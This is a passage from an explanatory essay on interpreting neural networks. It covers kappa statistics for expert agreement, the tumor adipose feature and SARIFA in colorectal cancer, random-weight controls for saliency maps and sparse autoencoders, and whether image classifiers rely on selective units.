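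The same raw agreement can produce a different kappa. Martin, Grosser and colleagues (2021), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)*, looked for a related pattern in 253 colon cancers, and their two raters also agreed on 90%. But they found the pattern in 31% of the tumors, which lowers chance agreement to about 57% and raises kappa to 0.77. Kappa can also be close to zero when raters agree on almost everything, which *Clinical Scores in Veterinary Medicine* describes as a kappa paradox. Suppose two experts each mark 5 of 100 patches as containing some pattern, and they mark different patches. They agree on the other 90, but kappa is −0.05. This matters for features because most are inactive on most inputs. If researchers test a label on randomly chosen patches, nearly all the correct answers will be "absent", and percentage agreement will be high even if the experts never agree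 on where the pattern is.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Each image's score is the share of pairs of raters who agree. If three of four pathologists answer "stroma" (connective tissue) and one answers "muscle", three of the six possible pairs agree, so the image scores 50%. The average over all images is the observed agreement. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's answers, squares each category's share of the total, and adds the squares. Cohen's kappa instead uses how often each rater chose each category.

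Krippendorff's alpha instead uses disagreement and equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, it is a better choice than Fleiss' kappa when some ratings are missing or when the categories have an order, such as low, medium and high, because Fleiss' kappa ignores that order.

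There is no standard scale for describing these numbers in words. A kappa of 0.77 is "good" on the scale Martin and colleagues used and "excellent" on the one in *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography*.

### Four pathologists and a network's images

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, measured how well experts agree on images generated from the internals of a pathology network. They trained four simple classifiers on top of a foundation model called UNI, one to distinguish nine kinds of colorectal tissue and three to distinguish sets of cancers. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, then labeled real images and two kinds of synthetic ones.

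Class images, the first kind, start as random noise. A program adjusts the pixels 8,192 times, each time raising the classifier's score for one class, such as "smooth muscle". The second kind makes up an activation atlas, a map of what one layer of the network represents. To build it, the team recorded the activity of layer 14 of 24 for every training patch and placed patches with similar activity close together on a flat map. They divided the map into a grid, averaged the activity within each cell, and generated an image that would produce that average.

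The pathologists chose from the names of the classes in each task, or marked an image as uncertain. Their agreement varied enormously:

| Images | Categories | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | Nine tissue classes | 0.75 |
| Class images | Nine tissue classes | 0.31 |
| Atlas | Nine tissue classes | 0.58 |
| Atlas, five cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas, five cancers | Adenocarcinomas separate | 0.59 |
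| Atlas, eight cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.30 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers | Adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Atlas, eleven cancers | Adenocarcinomas separate | 0.11 |

Adenocarcinomas are cancers that form glands, and those from different organs can look much alike. The only two in the five-cancer task were colon and rectal cancer. Treating them as separate categories lowered kappa from 0.82 to 0.59 with the same classifier. The choice of cancers mattered even more. With adenocarcinomas merged, both the five-cancer and eight-cancer tasks had four categories, but kappa was 0.82 for the five-cancer task and 0.30 for the eight-cancer task. In the five-cancer task, the pathologists had to tell adenocarcinoma from lymphoma, sarcoma and melanoma, which are very different tissues, while in the eight-cancer task they had to tell it from two kidney cancers and a lung cancer. The 0.82, which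 is the highest figure in the table, is therefore largely due to the task being easy.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. On real patches, the classifier for eleven cancers was right 86% of the time, so the network must carry information that separates them. The pathologists' kappa of 0.11 on the atlas could mean that this information is not yet explicit in layer 14, that averaging the activity blurred it, or that the generated images rendered it in a form that people don't recognize. (Krippendorff's alpha for the same answers was 0.24, perhaps because it treats an uncertain answer as missing.)

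The class images are the most instructive for the use claim. A program built each one to raise the classifier's score for a class, so they are more closely tied to the model's output than the atlas or the real photographs are. Of the three, the pathologists agreed least on the class images in the tissue task, so what raised the score was not always something all four would call by the same name. They recognized some classes well, including fat, with its large empty-looking cells, and dense crowds of lymphocytes. They had more trouble separating stroma from smooth muscle, both of which consist of long pink fibers.

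Gustav and colleagues interpret agreement as consistency in how experts read the images, "not model validation", and they did not try to measure whether the images were causally faithful to the model. The pathologists also had to choose among nine tissue classes or answer "uncertain", so they could not report that an image showed a staining artifact or a mixture of two tissues. Their agreement shows which of the offered names fits best, but a better name may be missing from the list.

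### Clinicians disagree about real images too

The 0.75 for real tissue is the most useful figure in the table because it measures how well these four people agree when no network is involved. Without it, readers could not tell whether 0.58 on the atlas is high or low. Many studies of features have no such baseline, and experts often agree poorly in ordinary practice.

Lymphovascular invasion, the spread of tumor cells into small vessels, is an established warning sign in colorectal cancer. L'Imperio and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pathologists' agreement on it, measured by kappa, was only 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides. For tumor budding, in which small groups of cells break away from the edge of the tumor, published kappas range from 0.41 to 0.93. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *PathoGaze1.0* that cancer diagnosis on whole slides is about 70% accurate on average,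 and that adding a second pathologist does not make diagnoses much more consistent.

Radiologists also have trouble agreeing. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 chest radiologists to check the findings listed for 1,000 X-rays, with three radiologists per image. Kappa between each radiologist's verdict on a list and the majority's was 0.622. For most individual findings it was above 0.74, with hiatal hernia highest at 0.809, but for airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) it was only 0.484.

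Even these figures overstate how much the radiologists agreed independently. AI models had drawn up the lists from the original radiology reports, and the radiologists saw those lists before giving their own opinions, which may have anchored their judgments. Each radiologist was also compared with a majority that included their own vote, which raises agreement even when the votes are random. If three people tossed coins instead of looking at the X-ray, each would be outvoted only when the other two coins both landed on the opposite side. That happens a quarter of the time, so each person would agree with the majority in 75% of cases. Chance agreement between two coins is 50%, so kappa would be (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A score of 0.622 on this measure is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement than the same score between two radiologists who worked separately.

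Experts can't be expected to agree on a feature's label more than they agree on the concept it names. If a feature tracked lymphovascular invasion perfectly, two pathologists who judged its patches might still reach a kappa of only 0.25, because the concept itself is hard to identify consistently. A feature for fat will produce high agreement because everyone recognizes fat. To find out whether a feature is unusually clear or unclear, researchers need to compare it with real examples of the same concept, judged by the same people.

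### The tumor adipose feature

The most thorough attempt to have experts confirm a pattern found with a neural network comes from *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021). Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues first trained a model to predict survival from slides from patients with stage II or III colorectal cancer. The model learned from the patients' outcomes, without labels showing which parts of the tumor mattered. They tested it on 1,239 patients from the same period and 738 more recent ones. In both groups, given one patient who died of the disease within five years and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first about 70% of the time.

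The team wanted to know what explained the risk scores. Age, sex, tumor grade, stage categories and other standard variables accounted for only 18% of the variance. So they used another network, which had been trained to tell similar images from dissimilar ones on ordinary photographs, not pathology slides. They ran 100,000 tumor patches through this network and sorted the embeddings into 200 clusters of patches that looked alike. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of the tumor that fell into each cluster, and used the 200 percentages to predict the survival model's score.

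The clusters explained 73% of the variance in the first group of patients and 80% in the second. Ten of them alone explained 57% and 61%. The team tried numbers of clusters from 10 to 500 and kept 200 because that gave the best fit to the survival model's scores in a separate set of patients. They had therefore partly selected for a close fit, although the result held up in patients whose data they hadn't used to choose the number.

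Pathologists described each of the ten clusters using only the patches nearest its center. Most of the descriptions would fit in a pathology report, with phrases about tumor grade, gland formation and the type of stroma. One began "Out of focus regions". The pathologists had recognized that pattern correctly, but it is a scanning artifact, not a property of the disease.

A larger share of these blurred patches was associated with a lower predicted risk, significantly in the first group of patients but not in the second. The survival model may have used blur to predict lower risk, which would be a shortcut. But the cluster also consisted mainly of low-grade tumor, which itself suggests lower risk, and another low-grade cluster without any blur had almost the same average score (−0.87, against −0.86). The regression can't separate the two explanations, but blurring sharp patches and checking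 whether their scores fall could.

The cluster with the strongest link to high risk showed small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumor cells next to fat. The team named it the tumor adipose feature, or TAF, though in the terms used here it is a pattern rather than a feature. The survival model gave these patches an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster and 1.03 for lymphovascular invasion, the highest-scoring known warning sign. The share of the tumor that TAF covered, on its own, predicted five-year survival nearly as well as the model did, scoring 66% and 68% on the measure where the model scored 70% and 69%.

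### Sharing a concept that differs from the cluster

Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether people could learto recognize TAF. The five participants, two pathologists and three non-pathologists, were all co-authors of the study. Each studied 50 patches from the cluster, practiced on 50 more with feedback, and then judged 200 new patches, half of which belonged to the cluster.

The three non-pathologists were right on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5% of the patches, and the two pathologists on 87.0% and 90.5%. Five people are too few to rank the groups, but medical training gave no visible advantage, and a short course with examples was enough to learn to recognize the pattern. The pathologists' expertise mattered earlier, when someone had to describe the pattern and ask what it might mean biologically.

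The two pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5% of the patches, more often than either agreed with the cluster. One contradicted the cluster on 26 patches and the other on 19, and they disagreed with each other on 13. Since there were only two possible answers, they must have both contradicted the cluster on (26 + 19 − 13) / 2 = 16 patches. If their disagreements with the cluster had been unrelated, the expected number would have been between two and three.

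So the pathologists shared an idea of TAF that was close to the cluster but not the same. A researcher who knew only that they agreed on 93.5% of the patches would have overestimated how well either pathologist understood what the network was grouping together. Experts who trained in similar ways and studied the same examples tend to make the same mistakes, and kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement.

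In L'Imperio's study, two pathologists with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology studied the published patches and discussed practice cases together. They then separately examined glass slides of the 258 cancers, from a hospital in Monza, Italy, under an ordinary microscope, without knowing what had happened to the patients. They scored TAF as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread. They gave the same score in 72% of cases, and the 90% agreement came from merging the first three categories. Because they had practiced together, these figures show that pathologists can learn to apply the label consistently, but not that they would have arrived at it on their own.

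The scores did predict survival. The main analysis, planned in advance, compared patients who had TAF in several places or more with everyone else, and adjusted for the stage of the cancer. Patients with that much TAF died at 1.55 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25). For deaths from the cancer itself, of which there were only 36, the ratio was 1.86 (95% interval 0.95 to 3.62), which was not statistically significant.

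Almost all of the effect came from widespread TAF. Patients with widespread TAF died at 1.87 times the rate of patients with no TAF, and died from the cancer at 2.29 times the rate. Both results were significant. TAF in one place or in several places made no difference to overall survival, with ratios of 0.91 and 1.00. The study involved one hospital and two pathologists, and L’Imperio and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable scoring system will need more hospitals and more pathologists.

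### Pathologists had found it on their own

While Wulczyn and colleagues were working on their clusters, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, noticed something similar during routine diagnosis. In some aggressive tumors, cancer cells at the advancing edge lay directly against fat cells, without the barrier of stroma or inflammation that surrounding tissue normally forms in reaction to an invading tumor. Martin and colleagues named these places Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas, or SARIFA. A tumor is SARIFA-positive if at least one gland, or a group of at least five tumor cells, directly touches fat. In a timed check of 40 cases, a pathologist took an average of 21 seconds per case. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.87 in a first group of 196 patients and 0.77 in a second group of 253.

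Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared the two patterns directly in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. Their team included researchers from both projects. They found SARIFA in 117 of 175 published TAF patches (66.9%) and in none of 125 patches from outside the cluster. In the remaining TAF patches, a strip of stroma or inflammation often separated the tumor from the fat, or only mucus from the tumor touched the fat. A few had no tumor next to the fat, only inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resembled tumor.

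All 25 of the patches nearest the cluster's center showed tumor directly touching fat, but only 16 of 25 patches drawn at random from the cluster did. Experts who saw only the 25 central patches could all have agreed to define the pattern as tumor touching fat, and that definition would have been wrong for about a third of the cluster.

Whether tumor cells touch fat or only lie near it may matter to patients. Among 138 cancers without SARIFA, 45 still had TAF, with tumor cells near fat but not touching it. Reitsam and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between these 45 and the other 93, and suggest that direct contact drives most of the effect. But the group was small, and overall survival tended to be shorter with TAF (p = 0.22), so closeness alone could still have a weaker effect.

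Evidence for SARIFA itself is now substantial. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled the published results. Across seven groups with 5,932 patients, SARIFA-positive patients died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01). Across five groups with 4,545 patients, the ratio for death from any cause was 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68). The original studies adjusted for other risk factors, though not all for the same ones, and results varied little between groups. Reported kappas ranged from 0.77 to 0.917.

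All of these studies were retrospective, and there were too few of them to check whether negative results had gone unpublished. Reitsam and Märkl have promoted the marker from early on, and one or both of them worked on most of the studies they pooled. But a Finnish team found the same association in two groups of its own patients.

This is a much better kind of agreement than a high kappa. The same unrepresentative patches can mislead two pathologists who look at the same gallery. The Augsburg pathologists had never seen the clusters, and the network had no access to their experience, so a common error is unlikely to have led both to tumor cells beside fat. Other networks have produced similar results. *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* describes one in which saliency maps unexpectedly marked fat cells close to tumor cells. But Reitsam and colleagues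 also mention a model whose predictions seemed to depend mostly on stroma and the cells that produce it.

### The wrong network

All this evidence supports the world claim. Tumor cells in contact with fat form a real pattern that pathologists can identify reliably and that predicts how long patients live. This would be true even if the survival model had never existed.

The use claim is about the survival model, but the experts examined only clusters from the image-similarity network, which is not used to compute the risk score. Removing the TAF cluster from that network would therefore not change any survival prediction. In the study of Gleason grading, by contrast, Zafeiriou and colleagues could set the cribriform features to zero and watch the grader's output change.

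There is some indirect evidence about the survival model. The regression shows that its scores rise with the amount of TAF in a tumor. The patch scores are more informative, because the model gave TAF patches the highest average score when it scored patches one at a time. Something in those patches must raise the score, but it could be the tumor's contact with fat, the ragged groups of tumor cells, the missing stroma, or the fat alone. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that TAF resembles irregular growth at the edge of a tumor. If the model responded only to that irregular growth, and such growth usually occurred near fat, the regression and the patch scores could look the same.

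One could first compare the model's scores for the 117 patches where tumor touches fat with its scores for the 58 where it does not. A better test would be to replace the fat with stroma in the images, leaving the tumor cells unchanged, and see whether the predicted risk falls. Neither test requires a pathologist to recognize anything new, and more raters or a higher kappa could not replace them.

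Agreement among experts also does not show that a model learned a feature from its training data. Wulczyn and colleagues used a network trained only on ordinary photographs to obtain a cluster that pathologists could name, teach and use to predict survival. Since a network can separate this pattern from other tissue without any training in pathology, finding it in a pathology model would not show that the model had learned it from slides.

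## Would features look familiar in a network that has learned nothing?

The network that grouped the tumor adipose patches had still learned a lot about edges, textures and shapes from ordinary photographs. Researchers can also examine a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

A network with random weights serves as a negative control because it measures how often an expert would recognize features without training. Suppose a linguist recognizes a pattern in 80 of 100 features from a trained language model. If the linguist also recognizes a pattern in 78 of 100 features from a copy with random weights, recognition hardly supports the claim that the model learned those patterns. If only 10 of the random features look familiar, recognition is good evidence that training made a difference. Either way, the examples for a recognized feature do share a pattern. Even a high recognition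 rate in the random network doesn't prove that training played no part in a particular feature of the trained model.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this kind of control to image classifiers. They took Inception v3, a network that names the objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random values one block of layers at a time, starting at the output. After each step they drew new saliency maps for the same pictures, including one of a junco, a small bird. A map that explains how the network recognizes the bird should degrade as the network loses that ability.

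The maps from GradCAM and from the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, changed substantially when the weights were randomized. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map of the bird even when every weight was random.

The result for a method called integrated gradients was more misleading. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible in the map regardless of the gradient. The bird's outline could still be seen after the team had scrambled several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, lost all relation to the original map almost as soon as the scrambling began. A person comparing the two maps by eye could easily miss that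 change.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare the shuffling to randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. An explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are reassigned can't have explained how the scans relate to them.

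Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Edges often coincide with what an expert considers important, since the outline of a bird or an organ is informative. An expert could therefore approve of such a map for good reasons unrelated to the network.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), shows that the outcome depends on the pictures as well as the method. In a photograph of a single bird, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the bird because there is little else to mark. The reply used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and networks whose task depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation on the trained networks marked the relevant object, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. So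 the method's maps can reflect training. Comparing trained and untrained networks is informative only if their results could be expected to differ, which makes a picture with one conspicuous object a poor test.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. That analysis did not correct for the number of tests. A scan covers thousands of small blocks of tissue, and if researchers test each one at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 in every 1,000 will pass by chance.

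Meloux and colleagues named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this experiment. They produced the same error with a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found several components of its activity that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove this result, as it would have for the salmon.

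Other false findings survive the correction because the signal is real but comes from the data. Meloux and colleagues showed this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activity. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But when the team repeated the analysis on 100 copies with random weights, probes on the trained model did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the copies. A random network still turns each word into the same list of numbers every time, so "terrible" and "superb" leave different traces, and a probe can learn which traces go with positive reviews.

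Their significance test is simple enough to use in any study of features:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of random copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network. If 3 of 100 copies do, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Trained networks did better than the random copies on other properties. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, although this margin was much smaller than their margin over guessing. The team also used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) already explained about 45% of the variance before the first layer. Layers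 with random weights lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

The difference between the trained and random layers shows only what training those layers contributed. Meloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison leaves out what the model learned there. With random embeddings, much of the 45% would presumably disappear. Researchers who report a random control therefore need to specify which weights they randomized.

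### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the control on SAE features. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on four versions of each model without normal training:

- every weight random, including the embeddings, but with the same mean and variance as in the trained model
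- trained embeddings, with all other weights random
- the model's actual starting weights, saved before its training began
- trained weights, but with a new random embedding each time a word occurred

An AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, took the place of the expert. For each of 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, it read passages that activated the feature and wrote a label. It then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that it rated a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

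In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three versions with random weights overlapped. The version with inconsistent embeddings scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

The version that scored near guessing was the only one of the four with a full set of trained weights. It failed because the network could not identify two occurrences of "coffee" as the same word. The networks with random weights could represent each word consistently, which was enough for high scores. In this experiment, successful labels depended more on the consistency of the input than on anything the network had learned.

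Heap and colleagues show how a random network could preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of the possible components and z lists how much of each is present, with most entries zero. A layer with random weights W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is unchanged, so an SAE can still find the components. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and in small simulations these left the structure largely intact or even sharpened it. Heap and colleagues do not settle which of these effects explains the results for language models.

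The features fit this account. One feature from a random network was active on "tasks", both in advice on earning cryptocurrency and in a passage about mitochondria. The AI labeled it as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, and a linguist would probably agree. The label is true of the text and passes as a description of when the feature is active, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything about tasks. Another feature was active on "papers", whether they were abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. A third was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

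The same could happen with images. A random filter applied across a slide still responds differently to smooth and grainy tissue, so some of the patches it responds to most strongly might well look familiar to a pathologist.

### Signs that training did matter

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, and they looked for a way to measure this. For each feature, they calculated the share pᵢ of its total activity that fell on each word or word fragment i in its top examples, and from these shares the entropy:

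H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the random models it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

A feature can have high entropy without being abstract. The version with inconsistent embeddings had the highest-entropy features, but they were active on arbitrary words and their labels failed. In the random networks, features that were active on a wider variety of words generally had worse labels. But the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had features with both high entropy and accurate labels, meaning that one description covered the many different words they were active on. This combination is much better evidence for the learning claim than a high score alone. The Llama feature that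 was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese is a good candidate, because random embeddings would give those words nothing in common.

Earlier studies had found differences between trained and random models that the average scores for large Pythia models did not show. Heap and colleagues cite one in which scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers, and another in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because the useful concepts in chess are not laid out in the input. A rare word such as "serendipitous" is a single item in a text, but a network has to work out a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) from the relation between several pieces.

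Image classifiers provide evidence from a different kind of control. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared each unit of a network with a large collection of images in which people had outlined objects, parts, textures and other concepts. A program marked the areas where a unit's activity was in its top 0.5%, then divided the overlap between those areas and a concept's outlines by the total area that either covered. The unit counted as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, but among units in the final convolutional layer that people found interpretable, human raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written.

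Bau and colleagues then rotated that layer in AlexNet, a network trained to classify scenes. Each of the 256 new units was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, so reversing it before the next layer would give exactly the same outputs. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for both networks in its rotation test.

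This is the opposite of what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The two studies used different judges as well as different networks. The annotators could name any pattern they noticed, while the program accepted only matches with a fixed list of concepts. A fixed list limits generous interpretations, but it misses anything nobody thought to include.

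The rotation test shows that units in AlexNet match nameable concepts more often than arbitrary directions do. It does not compare a trained network with an untrained one, because the rotated network has learned just as much as the original. Other results in the same study show that a network's detectors depend on its training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps, or some 2.6 million images. A network trained to add color to black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, presumably because its inputs contained no color.

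### A partly random sparse autoencoder

Even in a trained model, the analysis tool could be responsible for a feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the language model intact and randomizing part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. The team built three baselines:

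- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

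They compared these with fully trained SAEs, mainly on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Scoring was automated, with no human experts. To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 passages, and a second copy used the label to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the feature. Sparse probing measured how well one feature could classify texts, for example by sentiment. To test causal editing, a program transferred feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The editing score averages how well the intended change worked and how well everything else was preserved.

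The headline results are close. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these scores do not all belong to the same baseline:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
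| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder's 0.55 for causal editing is poor, because an edit that did nothing should score about 0.5 by failing to move Paris but leaving the other facts alone. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues compared, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

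The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a direction that reaches 0.6 can have learned a lot. Korznikov and colleagues use a stricter standard, calculating that these directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows much less learning, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores are therefore not very sensitive to how much the directions learn, although this doesn't make the soft-frozen SAE random.

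The most relevant baseline for recognition by experts is the encoder frozen at random values, because the encoder selects the examples an expert sees. The other two baselines have encoders that learned normally, so they can be expected to select sensible examples. Only about 30% of features from the random encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Randomly chosen activation patterns looked much less meaningful than learned ones, at least to the AI judge.

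All of these SAEs were applied to a trained language model, so a familiar feature in a partly random SAE could still reflect something that Gemma had learned. The study gives good reason to distrust benchmark scores as proof that an SAE has found the right features, but it does not test whether the model's training produced those features. Testing that requires a control like Heap's, in which the model itself is random.

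Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known directions. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each data point. Some directions were common and others rare, as seems to be the case in real models. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

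These directions were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text, and 3,200 of them were crowded into 100 dimensions. But the comparison is exact and does not require a judge. An SAE can summarize its data well even when most of its features correspond to nothing in the process that generated the data.

### The same data, a different seed

In a real model nobody knows the true directions, but researchers can train an SAE twice and check whether both runs produce the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that sets the SAE's random starting weights. They paired the two SAEs' features to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity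 of at least 0.7 in each.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model shared only 42% of about 33,000 features in Pythia-160m, and only 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. These figures depend on the SAE's size and design. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with a different design found that more than 90% of features were shared, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design.

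Shared features had better labels on average, according to an automated score, but many features without a partner also had good labels. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and was active on fragments of words.

A lawyer would recognize the citation feature, and the model may well process such citations distinctively. But whether the SAE learned a separate feature for them depended on its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

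Groups of features may be more stable than single ones. The cribriform scores in the Gleason study were sums over 24 features, and they hardly changed when Zafeiriou and colleagues retrained the SAE. Such a sum can stay the same even if the individual features change. When a label belongs to a single feature, researchers can train a second SAE and look for a matching feature before they ask a specialist what it means.

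## Do image classifiers depend on the units people recognize?

A network can learn a feature during training and then not use it. In 2018, researchers began to argue about how often this happens in image classifiers, after one team found that the units easiest to name mattered no more than the others. Many of the disputed units respond to everyday things that nearly everyone can recognize, such as beds, waterfalls and snow, so the studies didn't need specialists.

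### Selective and confusing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it favors one class of images. Their class selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 on trucks and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

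The team then removed units one at a time by setting their activity to zero, and measured how much worse the network did over all its test images. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

If a network depends mainly on its selective units, removing them should do the most damage to its performance. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. The later layers, where units are more selective, showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units also did no more damage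 than removing the others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on studying highly selective units, or on generating an ideal image for a unit, "may be misleading".

The index only roughly measures how recognizable a unit is to people. Suppose a CIFAR-10 unit responds to fur and is equally active on cats, dogs, deer and horses, but inactive on the other six classes. People could easily name it from its top-activating examples, yet it scores only 0.5. The team got similar results with mutual information, which also accounts for information a unit carries about several classes. But they tested selectivity only for classes, and they note that their result may not extend to features such as fur.

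### One unit and 365 classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Three of the four researchers had worked on Network Dissection, the program that matches units with concepts, so they had reason to defend the study of single units. They accepted and replicated the earlier result, but they also looked at what happened to each class separately.

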